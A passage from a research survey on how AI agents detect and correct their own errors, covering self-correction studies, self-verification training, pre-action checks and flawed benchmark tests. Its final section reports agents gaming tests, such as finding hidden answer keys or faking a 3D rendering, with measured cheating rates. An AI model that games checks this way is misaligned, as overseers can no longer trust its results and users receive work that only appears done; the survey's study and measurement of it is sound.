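Wang and colleagues also tested discarding guidance more directly, by comparing their system with a version that stored it for later tasks. Discarding it helped in all four settings, by 3.3 and 6.7 points with Qwen and by 12.3 and 28.0 points with Llama. This is good evidence against storing that guidance, but errors in it may not be the reason, because correct advice for one task may still distract the agent during the next.

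Results with filtered rules support this explanation. When GPT-5.5 checked new rules before they entered a rules-only memory, success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

In *Just-in-Time Memory*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce describe a similar system that stores whole attempts and uses a trained model to write temporary guidance from them. It beat the strongest competing method by 16.2 points on household tasks, 16.3 on shopping and 3.9 on τ²-bench, averaged over several task orders. They explain the gain differently, arguing that a summary written before the next task is known may leave out details that task needs.

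Errors can still spread through stored attempts after advice is discarded. If the airline agent's guidance recommends retrying the certificate, the attempt that follows this guidance stays in memory after the guidance is deleted. Zhou and colleagues try to keep bad attempts out of memory by storing only those that the agent's own model judges successful, but an attempt that it wrongly approves becomes an example for later tasks. Such an example could do more harm than a wrong written lesson if, as Zhao and colleagues found, agents rely more on past attempts than on advice.

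## Self-correction when the agent has only its own judgement

If an agent fixes an error before it finishes a task, the error never enters its memory. Errors are hardest to fix when the agent has no external check on its work, such as a test result or another grader's verdict. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this case intrinsic self-correction. The model answers, rereads its answer and decides whether to change it, without any new information.

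### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Suppose a model calculates the price of 12 tickets at $15 each with a 10% discount, but applies the discount twice and answers $145.80. To correct itself, it has to detect that the answer is wrong, find the second discount, and repair the solution to get $162.

A model can be good at one of these steps and bad at another. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on their own wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of them as wrong but repaired only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognized 10% and repaired 29%, apparently because it often got the right answer by solving the problem again. But GPT-3.5's 82% is weak evidence of skill, because a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

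Models sometimes miss errors that they have the knowledge to detect. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had a "blind spot" of 64.5%, which is roughly the share of errors they could correct in a user's message but missed in their own output. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found a signal inside models that predicts which errors they can correct, although the behavioral signals it tested did not.

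Models often misjudge where their reasoning went wrong. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that reviewed free-flowing reasoning tended to place the error later than it occurred. A model that restarts from that later point keeps the original mistake. Dividing the reasoning into separate steps made the error easier to find.

An agent can fail to correct its errors even when something else detects them. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions that followed set rules. LLM judges identified the questions that broke a rule, and the models analyzed what had gone wrong and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but 484 of the 567 new attempts that failed had the same kind of fault as before.

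### Errors fixed and right answers spoiled

Revision can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *p*)*f* − *pd*

Suppose a model fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. For every 100 questions:

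| Right at first | Fixed | Spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| 70 | 9 | 7 | 72 |
| 90 | 3 | 9 | 84 |
| 95 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 87 |

At 70% initial accuracy, revision barely helps, and it would slightly lower accuracy if the model changed 13% of its right answers to wrong ones instead of 10%. At 90% initial accuracy, with the 10% rate and the same rate of fixing wrong answers, revision lowers accuracy by six points, because the model starts with many more right answers than wrong ones.

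According to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), revision helps only if *f*, the share of wrong answers the model fixes, is greater than *d* multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *d* is the share of right answers it spoils and *p* is its accuracy before revision. The multiplier is 2.3 at 70% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time and spoils 10% of its right answers would lose accuracy even if it fixed every error.

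### What the 2023 experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again after reading the review. Earlier researchers had reported large gains from similar procedures, including in the Reflexion experiments on HotpotQA. But in those experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revision once they matched, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

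The gains disappeared when the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | One round, no answer key | Two rounds, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
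| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Even the gain with the answer key may reflect little skill at correction. The common-sense questions had five options each. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the remaining options after each rejection, two guesses would have fixed half of its errors and raised its score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved.

In a sample of 200 mathematics problems, GPT-4's right answers fell from 191 to 183 after the first round of self-correction. Since only nine answers were wrong at first, Reitich calculates that the model changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

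Huang and colleagues also tested whether the extra computation could be used better. When GPT-3.5 answered each mathematics problem nine times and a program took the most common answer, accuracy was 88.2%. Accuracy was 83.0% when copies of the model debated one another and produced the same number of responses.

### The reply: neutral prompts and no randomness

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argued that the procedure had pushed models into changing their answers, because an instruction to find problems suggests that there are some. They instead asked the model in neutral terms to verify its answer, and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

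GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions no longer collapsed. It rose from 75.9% to between 76.0% and 76.5%, depending on whether the model gave its verdict before or after its reasons. The larger gain is about seven questions out of 1,221. When the model had first answered without reasoning, revision raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 75.9%, the same score it got by reasoning from the start.

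These results show that a badly worded prompt can do great harm, but they are poor evidence of a useful ability to self-correct. Randomness can't explain all the earlier losses, because GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 both lost accuracy even though Huang and colleagues had set their temperature to zero. With its most neutral prompt, GPT-4-Turbo lost only one of 200 mathematics problems, but it gained none.

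### Newer models

Recent models can often improve their answers without outside help, so the 2023 finding that models could not do this no longer holds as a general rule. The gains are reliable mainly where an answer is easy to check. On other tasks, models still change many right answers to wrong ones.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of problem. In SAT puzzles, the model has to set a list of variables to true or false so that a logical formula is satisfied. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. Some of the results, as percentages of all questions, were:

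| Model and problems | Right at first | Fixed | Spoiled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | +14.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 | +6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | +1.2 |

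Like Sudoku, SAT puzzles are easier to check than to solve, so the models rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose, but only because it had so few right answers to begin with. Stav and colleagues did not test whether a majority vote would have made better use of the extra computation.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open models, some with reasoning training. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. All five ways of asking for a revision that Zhang compared on the reading questions lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it least, which supports Liu and colleagues' point about wording but not their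 claim of a gain.

Some apparent self-correction is only better formatting. A scoring program marks an answer wrong if it can't find it in the text, so a model can gain points by stating the same answer more clearly. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated these cases from real changes of answer. In a small test of two large models, revision raised scores by up to 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from cases where the program could read the answer both before and after revision. Better formatting may also explain the largest mathematics gain Zhang reports, in which Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, since 17.4% is suspiciously low for grade-school problems.

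The newest models still vary in how their corrections balance against new mistakes. In *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), thirteen models chose between designs for computer systems using a flawed simulator, then reviewed their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and got 15 newly wrong, for a gain of one point. GPT-6 Astra also improved, mostly by returning to sound designs it had first rejected. But during the review, the models could open files they had skipped before. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed code in only 4% of first attempts but had read it by the end in 80% of conversations, so much of its improvement may have come from new evidence.

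Reasoning models also correct some of their mistakes while they think, before giving an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the written reasoning of eight such models on mathematics problems. After a model had reached a possible answer, more than 90% of its further checks left the answer unchanged. These checks took up 17% to 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. In *AhaPro* (2026), a test with Chinese picture puzzles, Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected only 20 of 203 wrong first answers during its reasoning and changed 4 right ones to wrong ones.

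A developer could limit the damage by having the agent revise only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained classifiers to select these answers from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% when it revised only the answers a classifier selected. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on cause and effect, however, the classifier blocked every useful revision and left accuracy at 56.1%, although always revising would have raised it to 83.7%. Training the classifiers also required correct answers.

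### Training a model to check its own solutions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained the model itself to judge its answers. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems.
2. A program compares each answer with the correct one and labels it right or wrong. It discards unreadable solutions and any problem on which all eight answers were wrong.
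3. The program picks 128 solutions from varied problems, half of them right and half wrong. Without this balance, a model could earn high rewards by always giving the more common verdict.
4. The model judges each solution without seeing its label. It earns a reward when its verdict matches the label, and RLVR updates its weights.

The model became about as good at solving problems as a model trained to solve them, even though it was never rewarded for solving one. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The last column is for models that alternated between the two kinds of training.

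| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

The models trained to judge also wrote much shorter solutions. The largest used about a quarter as much text as its counterpart trained to solve. Chen and colleagues think that it learned to check its work only when something was wrong. As evidence, they report that when they inserted mistakes into partly finished solutions, the model trained to judge recovered more often.

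The advantage in judging was smaller for larger models. When judging another system's solutions, the smallest model trained to judge scored 16 points higher than its counterpart trained to solve, but the largest scored less than one point higher. All three models belong to the Qwen family, whose mathematics scores have risen even under random rewards, so a comparison with randomly labeled solutions would make the result more convincing.

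The trained model can check a new solution without an answer key, but every label in its training came from one. The method can therefore be used on new problems similar to those that already have answer keys, but not to start in a field without any. Chen and colleagues tested it only in mathematics.

### Learning from a majority vote

A model can also produce its own labels. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers a problem many times, a program treats the most common answer as correct, and training rewards the attempts that gave it. This works if the model is right more often than it makes any one mistake.

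The rewards can be fairly accurate even when the vote is wrong. Suppose three of a model's ten answers are the same wrong number, one is right, and the other six are wrong in different ways. The vote picks the wrong number, so the program misjudges four answers, but it correctly rejects the other six. Training then makes the model more consistent. Once nine answers in ten are the same wrong number, at most one reward in ten is accurate, and the model gives few other answers that could help it recover.

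Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. When they trained a small Qwen model with TTRL, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the vote's accuracy stayed at only about 70% of problems. As with the panels of judges described earlier, agreement is weak evidence when the voters share their mistakes, and here training makes the voters more alike.

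Their method, CoVerRL, trains one model as both answerer and checker:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and a program finds the most common answer.
2. The model judges a sample of the solutions that reached this answer. If it doesn't approve more than half of them, the program drops the problem from that round.
3. The model earns rewards as a checker for approving solutions with the most common answer and rejecting a solution with the rarest one.
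4. When the model rejects a solution, it writes new ones, and those that reach the most common answer earn a reward.

Pan and colleagues tested three models on three mathematics benchmarks and a set of hard science questions. The averages, in percent, were:

| Model | TTRL, final answer | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.4 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
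| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

More than half of the gain was already in the first answers, and revision added about two points. With the small Qwen model, more than 90% of rewards stayed accurate, and the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%. If that share counts only the problems the checker kept, some of the rise may come from dropping hard ones.

The trained checker is useful but far from reliable. On one of the easier benchmarks, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging its own solutions from 54.0% to 86.5%. On AIME problems, it reached only 58.8%. About 85% of the model's first answers to those problems were wrong, so a checker that rejected every answer would have been more accurate.

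CoVerRL can make a shared mistake less common only if the majority answer is right on most other problems. The checker may then learn to recognize sound solutions and notice when a popular answer lacks one. But no training step uses answers known to be correct, so if the model makes the same mistake on most problems of some type, the checker learns to approve that mistake.

### Trying to refute an action before taking it

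An agent that acts on a user's accounts needs to catch some errors before they happen, because it may not be able to undo a payment or a sent message. Looking for reasons to go ahead is often not enough. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent splitting a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and finds the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest canceled.

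Their method, BlackSwan, has the agent look for evidence against its own plan. Whenever the agent proposes an action that would change something, it goes through these steps:

1. It writes down what the action should achieve, such as charging each person who attended an equal share.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, for example that someone on the guest list did not come.
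3. It tests each suspicion against what it has already seen or by looking up more information, without changing anything.
4. If it confirms a suspicion, it drops the action and plans a new one. Otherwise, it carries out the action, even if some suspicions remain unresolved.

The agent has to finish its list of suspicions before it starts testing them. If it could add more along the way, it might add only those it expected to dismiss.

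Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday requests across nine simulated apps. WebShop is a simulated online store. Qwen3.5-27B completed these percentages of tasks, with its reasoning mode on for AppWorld:

| Method | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check before acting | 72.4 | 58.4 | 38.1 |
| Written advice from training tasks | 80.2 | 65.5 | – |
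| Checking that the action's conditions hold | 79.4 | 63.5 | – |
| BlackSwan | 88.3 | 84.7 | 50.8 |

The third method is ACCORD, which Oh and colleagues had to rebuild from its published description. ACCORD's developers had reported 69.8% on the challenge tasks, still 14.9 points below BlackSwan's score.

Looking for faults helped only when the agent wrote down its suspicions first. In a separate comparison on the challenge tasks, without the reasoning mode, agents that listed suspected faults completed 81.6% of tasks, while agents that listed conditions to confirm completed 76.0%. When neither kind of agent wrote a list first, both completed about 73%.

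BlackSwan also stopped the agent from ending some tasks before they were finished. It rejected the action that would have ended the task in 20.7% of failed attempts and only 2.9% of successful ones. In terms of the earlier calculation, it was about seven times as likely to intervene when an attempt needed fixing as when intervening risked spoiling a success.

With three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as an agent without its checks, but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. It also can't determine what an ambiguous request means, and may keep flagging the same possible problem in one plan after another.

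BlackSwan goes beyond intrinsic self-correction because the agent uses its own judgment only to form suspicions, which it then checks against evidence in the apps. The agent would not have discovered the guest's cancellation by rereading its plan, since the information was in a message it had not opened.

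## Executable task environments as a source of correction

An executable environment can expose many mistakes that an agent would miss when rereading its own work, such as splitting the dinner bill with a guest who had canceled. But environments differ in what they offer, and each correction method needs something different from them.

### What an environment supplies

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. Its edits change the actual files, and it can run the program to see the effect. If an edit contains a syntax error, the computer prints a message naming the faulty line. Afterwards, a developer can run tests to check whether the fix works, then restore the original files so the agent can try again.

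| What the environment supplies | What someone can learn from it | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Real consequences | What an action changed | Checking work during a task |
| Error messages | That an action failed, and often where | Repairing a mistake, writing lessons without a verdict |
| Resets | How different attempts at the same task compare | RLVR, retrying after a reflection |
| A final test | Whether the finished attempt counts as a success | RLVR, memories that sort attempts by verdict |

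Error messages reveal only the mistakes that stop an action from running. For example, if an agent charges a guest who canceled, the payment app would process the charge normally because it is a valid transaction. The agent can find that mistake only by looking at other records.

Outside software, consequences and error messages are much more common than resets and final tests. An agent in a company's live email system can see whether a message was sent, but it can't undo the customer's reaction, and no program can decide whether the message solved the customer's problem. The agent could still write lessons from failed actions, but ordinary RLVR would not work there. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats checking and going back as separate tools. Checking can keep new errors out, while returning to an earlier state limits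 the damage from errors already made.

### How developers build environments

Software projects already contain most of what an environment needs. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, consists of reported problems and developers' fixes from 12 popular Python projects (*Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, 2026). According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), SWE-bench's builders looked for past code changes that resolved a reported problem and added tests. They kept a task if the tests failed on the old code and passed on the new code. The agent receives the old code and the problem report, and its patch, or proposed change, is accepted if it passes the tests. Each attempt usually runs in a container, a package of files and software that starts in the same state every time.

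SWE-bench Verified has 500 human-checked tasks, and the newer SWE-bench Pro has 731. SWE-Gym, a collection for training agents, has 2,438, of which *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) counts 2,265 as usable and distinct. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) drew on a pool of 11,806 public tasks from three collections, in which an agent works by typing commands into a terminal.

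Most other computer work doesn't produce such tests, so developers simulate the work and write the tests themselves. AppWorld's simulated apps, for example, contain made-up people and accounts, so an agent can send a wrong payment without costing anyone money. A program can then inspect the accounts and restore them for the next attempt.

A simulation contains only what its developers put into it. That is why one agent that Dong and colleagues reviewed could not report a battery level, a trivial task on a real laptop. A language model playing a customer may also respond more patiently or state requests more clearly than real customers do. RoboBugBench tests repairs to robot software in a physics simulator, so a repair that passes might still fail on a real robot.

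### Written lessons with and without answer labels

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE), tested the same memory method on tasks where the agent's code runs and on financial questions where a wrong answer produces no error. They also compared learning with and without answer labels, meaning the correct answers or other ground truth. In their method, one model fills three roles:

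1. The Generator attempts a task with the memory in view and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector reads the attempt and any feedback, works out what went right or wrong, and extracts lessons. It can refine them over several rounds.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into short entries. An ordinary program adds these to the memory and removes near-duplicates, leaving the other entries intact.

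The program prevents a failure that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. In an older system, a model rewrote the whole memory after every task. It once shortened the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step, and accuracy on AppWorld fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without memory. Within ACE, adding entries separately raised the average score on AppWorld's normal tasks from 56.9% to 70.3%.

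The main AppWorld result averages completion rates for single tasks and groups of related tasks, across normal and harder tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 42.4% without memory. After practice on separate tasks, it scored 57.2% without labels, a gain of 14.8 points, and 59.4% with them, a gain of 17.0. The Reflector had access to which pieces of code had run or failed, and this was evidently enough for most of the improvement.

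Other models gained less, and labels again made little difference. GPT-OSS-120B gained 4.8 points without labels and 5.9 with them. GPT-5.1, which attempted only the normal tasks, gained 7.1 points without labels and 6.0 with them.

On the financial questions, labels sometimes mattered much more. In FiNER, the model assigns one of 139 types to items in financial documents. In Formula, it applies a financial concept and calculates an answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 either practiced before the test or learned during it, updating its memory after each test question. It answered these percentages correctly:

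| How the model learned | Answer labels | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Practice before the test | Yes | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| Practice before the test | No | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| During the test | Yes | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| During the test | No | 67.3 | 78.5 |

Learning without labels during the test lowered the FiNER score by 3.4 points but raised the Formula score by 11.0. A likely reason is that the model can see nothing on FiNER that contradicts a wrong type. If two types have similar meanings and the model prefers the wrong one, the Reflector can easily write a lesson defending that choice, which the Generator then reads before later questions. The model can check more of a calculation itself, by redoing the arithmetic or noticing that a profit margin of 4,000% is implausible. Zhang and colleagues list the correctness of a formula among the reliable kinds of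 feedback.

Memory without labels does not always harm performance on FiNER, since only DeepSeek lost accuracy. In the same setting, GPT-OSS-120B gained 3.9 points on FiNER and 13.5 on Formula, GPT-5.1 gained 1.7 and 6.0, and Llama-3.3-70B gained 1.1 on FiNER. The larger gains on Formula for GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.1 support a real difference between the tasks.

Being able to check calculations can't fully explain ACE's gain on Formula, because the older system that rewrote its whole memory lost 5.0 points on Formula without labels, using the same DeepSeek model. The scoring also required an exact match, so some of the gain may come from lessons about how to write a number rather than how to calculate it. Zhang and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

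On FiNER, the choice of Reflector mattered less than the feedback it received. With labels, DeepSeek's accuracy after practice was 76.6% when GPT-OSS-120B was the Reflector and 78.5% when GPT-5.1 was. When DeepSeek reflected on its own attempts without labels, accuracy reached only 71.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also told the Reflector to give deliberately harmful advice at some updates. Accuracy on FiNER still rose by 5.4 points with harmful advice at every fifth update, but fell by 4.0 points with harmful advice at every update. Occasional bad lessons did limited harm when labels helped keep most other lessons sound. Without labels, wrong lessons may more often be systematic.

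### Ten agents checking their own work

While ACE's agents learned from errors across tasks, Luo and colleagues examined whether agents find and fix their errors within a single task. Ten models attempted each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench2.1 three times, typing commands into a terminal to do things like compile a program or set up a service.

A trajectory shows the result of an agent's check, but not whether the solution was actually right at that moment. Luo and colleagues recovered this missing information by replaying the attempts:

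1. Three LLM judges read the trajectory and identify the command after which the agent first had a complete solution. They also record whether the agent's first round of checks showed an error.
2. A program starts a fresh copy of the environment and runs the recorded commands up to that point.
3. The benchmark's official tests decide whether the reconstructed solution is right.

One agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* equals *m* + *n* in Coq, a proof-checking language. Its first complete proof failed to compile, and the error message showed the line and the two expressions that didn't match. The agent corrected that step, and the proof compiled.

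On average, agents checked 99.5% of their first complete solutions. The checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of those. When a check showed an error, the solution really was wrong 93% of the time. When the check passed, the solution was right only 52% of the time. The table gives percentages for five of the models and the average of all ten:

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Solutions right after a passed check | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
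|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 29.8 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3 | 66.0 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 64.2 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 67.3 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 78.7 |
| Average of ten models | 31.9 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 |

A passed check is weak evidence that a solution is right, partly because most first solutions were wrong. Of every 100 first solutions, about 32 were right and 68 were wrong, and checks passed about 29 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones. GPT-5.5 detected fewer of its wrong solutions than Qwen3.5-9B did, but its passed checks were more than twice as reliable because it made far fewer mistakes. Its mistakes may also have been harder to notice.

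The definitions were lenient. Looking at whether a file existed counted as a check, so the 99.5% doesn't show that agents checked thoroughly. An error counted as detected if it was visible in the output, even if the agent overlooked it at first, so some of the failed repairs may be failures to notice the error. The judges were 77% to 87% accurate on 20 trajectories whose labels people had corrected.

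Even so, accuracy rose by 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one, far more than most models gained by rereading their answers without new evidence. Repairing errors found in the first round of checks accounts for about 19 of these points, by a rough calculation from each model's results. Some of the improvement is not correction in the ordinary sense, because the judges were told to count an early draft as a complete solution even if the agent planned to test and revise it.

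### Training agents to check and repair

A common way to improve a weaker model is to train it to imitate complete attempts by a stronger one. In those attempts, the stronger model checks its own solutions, which may contain different mistakes from the weaker model's. Luo and colleagues instead had the weaker model, the student, produce a complete solution. A stronger teacher, GLM-5.2, then took over in the same environment, with instructions to check the solution, repair any errors and check again. The researchers kept the attempts that passed the official tests, removed the teacher's instructions and trained the student to imitate only the teacher's part.

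They compared this method with imitation of complete teacher attempts, using about 7,500 training examples on the same tasks for both. The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Imitating whole attempts | Imitating checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench2.1 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench2.1 | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
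| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench2.1 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

The new method raised success on terminal tasks by 9.7 to 16.9 points. It also largely avoided the losses on SWE-bench Verified, which neither method had trained the models for. After training, the agents wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text but took fewer turns, so they used slightly fewer tokens in total.

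The improvement came from better first solutions as well as better checking. On average, first solutions became 5.5 points more accurate, and the gain from first to final solution grew by 7.2 points. It is less certain that the student must produce the starting solutions itself. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-9B scored 33.3% when it learned from repairs to its own solutions and 29.2% when it learned from repairs to the teacher's. With three runs each and standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.4 points, this difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

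For this kind of training, the environment has to show the teacher the consequences of the student's work, including error messages. It also has to provide resets and a final test so that developers can collect successful examples. If the test accepts a bad repair, the student learns to imitate it.

### Tests that accept wrong code or reject right code

The tests in a public benchmark of real software can accept many wrong patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They added tests for code that the existing ones never reached, then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the top 30 agents' previously accepted patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

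If these new verdicts are right and the original tests rejected no correct patch, 37.8% of the leading agent's patches were wrong, and 16.6% were wrong but passed the original tests. The original tests therefore accepted 44% of the wrong patches, a slightly worse false acceptance rate than that of the grader in the first worked example. Training on such tests would reinforce every accepted error, and, as Moya and colleagues proved, the training record alone would not be enough to identify those errors.

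Strengthened tests can also be faulty. Before their main experiment, Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks in which a new test depended on details of the official fix, and they revised or removed those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the number of rejected patches still depends on what the revised tests assume. *RoboBugBench* cites a finding that 29.6% of accepted patches behaved differently from the official fix. These patches weren't necessarily all wrong, because a bug report often allows more than one sensible behavior.

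Tests that reject correct code usually require something the task never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to remove such tests, by having people review 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), OpenAI later reviewed 138 of those 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to have problems, so this percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 have such tests.

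Newer benchmarks have similar problems. One project revised 102 of 119 SWE-bench Pro tasks with publicly reported faults, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used an LLM-based audit to score the tests in three benchmarks and kept only tasks above a quality threshold: 461 of 731 from SWE-bench Pro, 278 of 300 from SWE-bench Multilingual and 110 of 113 from DeepSWE. A low score does not prove that a test gives wrong results, because the score also reflects how strong and relevant the tests were.

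The audit of SWE-Gym in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* used a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for faults, but a suspected fault counted only if the models could reproduce it by running code. To show that a test was too narrow, for example, they had to write an alternative fix that the test rejected. A model still had to judge whether the alternative was reasonable.

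Faults were also hard to repair. The models tried to add the missing requirement to the task description without giving away the solution, and the repaired task had to pass the audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded.

Overly narrow tests slow training down. They can also reward a model for reproducing hidden details of the official fix, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out. A model that remembers the project's real code from earlier training may have an advantage over one that solves the problem well in a different way.

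### Agents that satisfy the test and not the task

An agent can also get errors accepted by exploiting the test, for instance by finding a hidden answer key. The security startup Gray Swan measured how often agents did this in 25 scenarios, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were each at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

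The rates depend heavily on the scenarios, so developers can't use a published rate to predict how often an agent will exploit their own tests. The large differences between models are still a good reason to measure it. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of any model tested, at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gemini and DeepSeek were at 75%, and Grok was at 78%.

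Cheating can be hard to detect from the final result alone. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, gave the example of an agent that used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. NIST, the US government's standards institute, searched records of past evaluations, including some on SWE-bench Verified, for agents that had used information they would not have in a realistic setting. People confirmed every case that NIST reported, but its search tool may have missed others.

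Simple instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating, according to Mazeika. They are a weak defense if the agent keeps learning from the same test, because a successful exploit earns the same reward as honest work. An agent with memory might save the exploit as a useful procedure.

### False tool results

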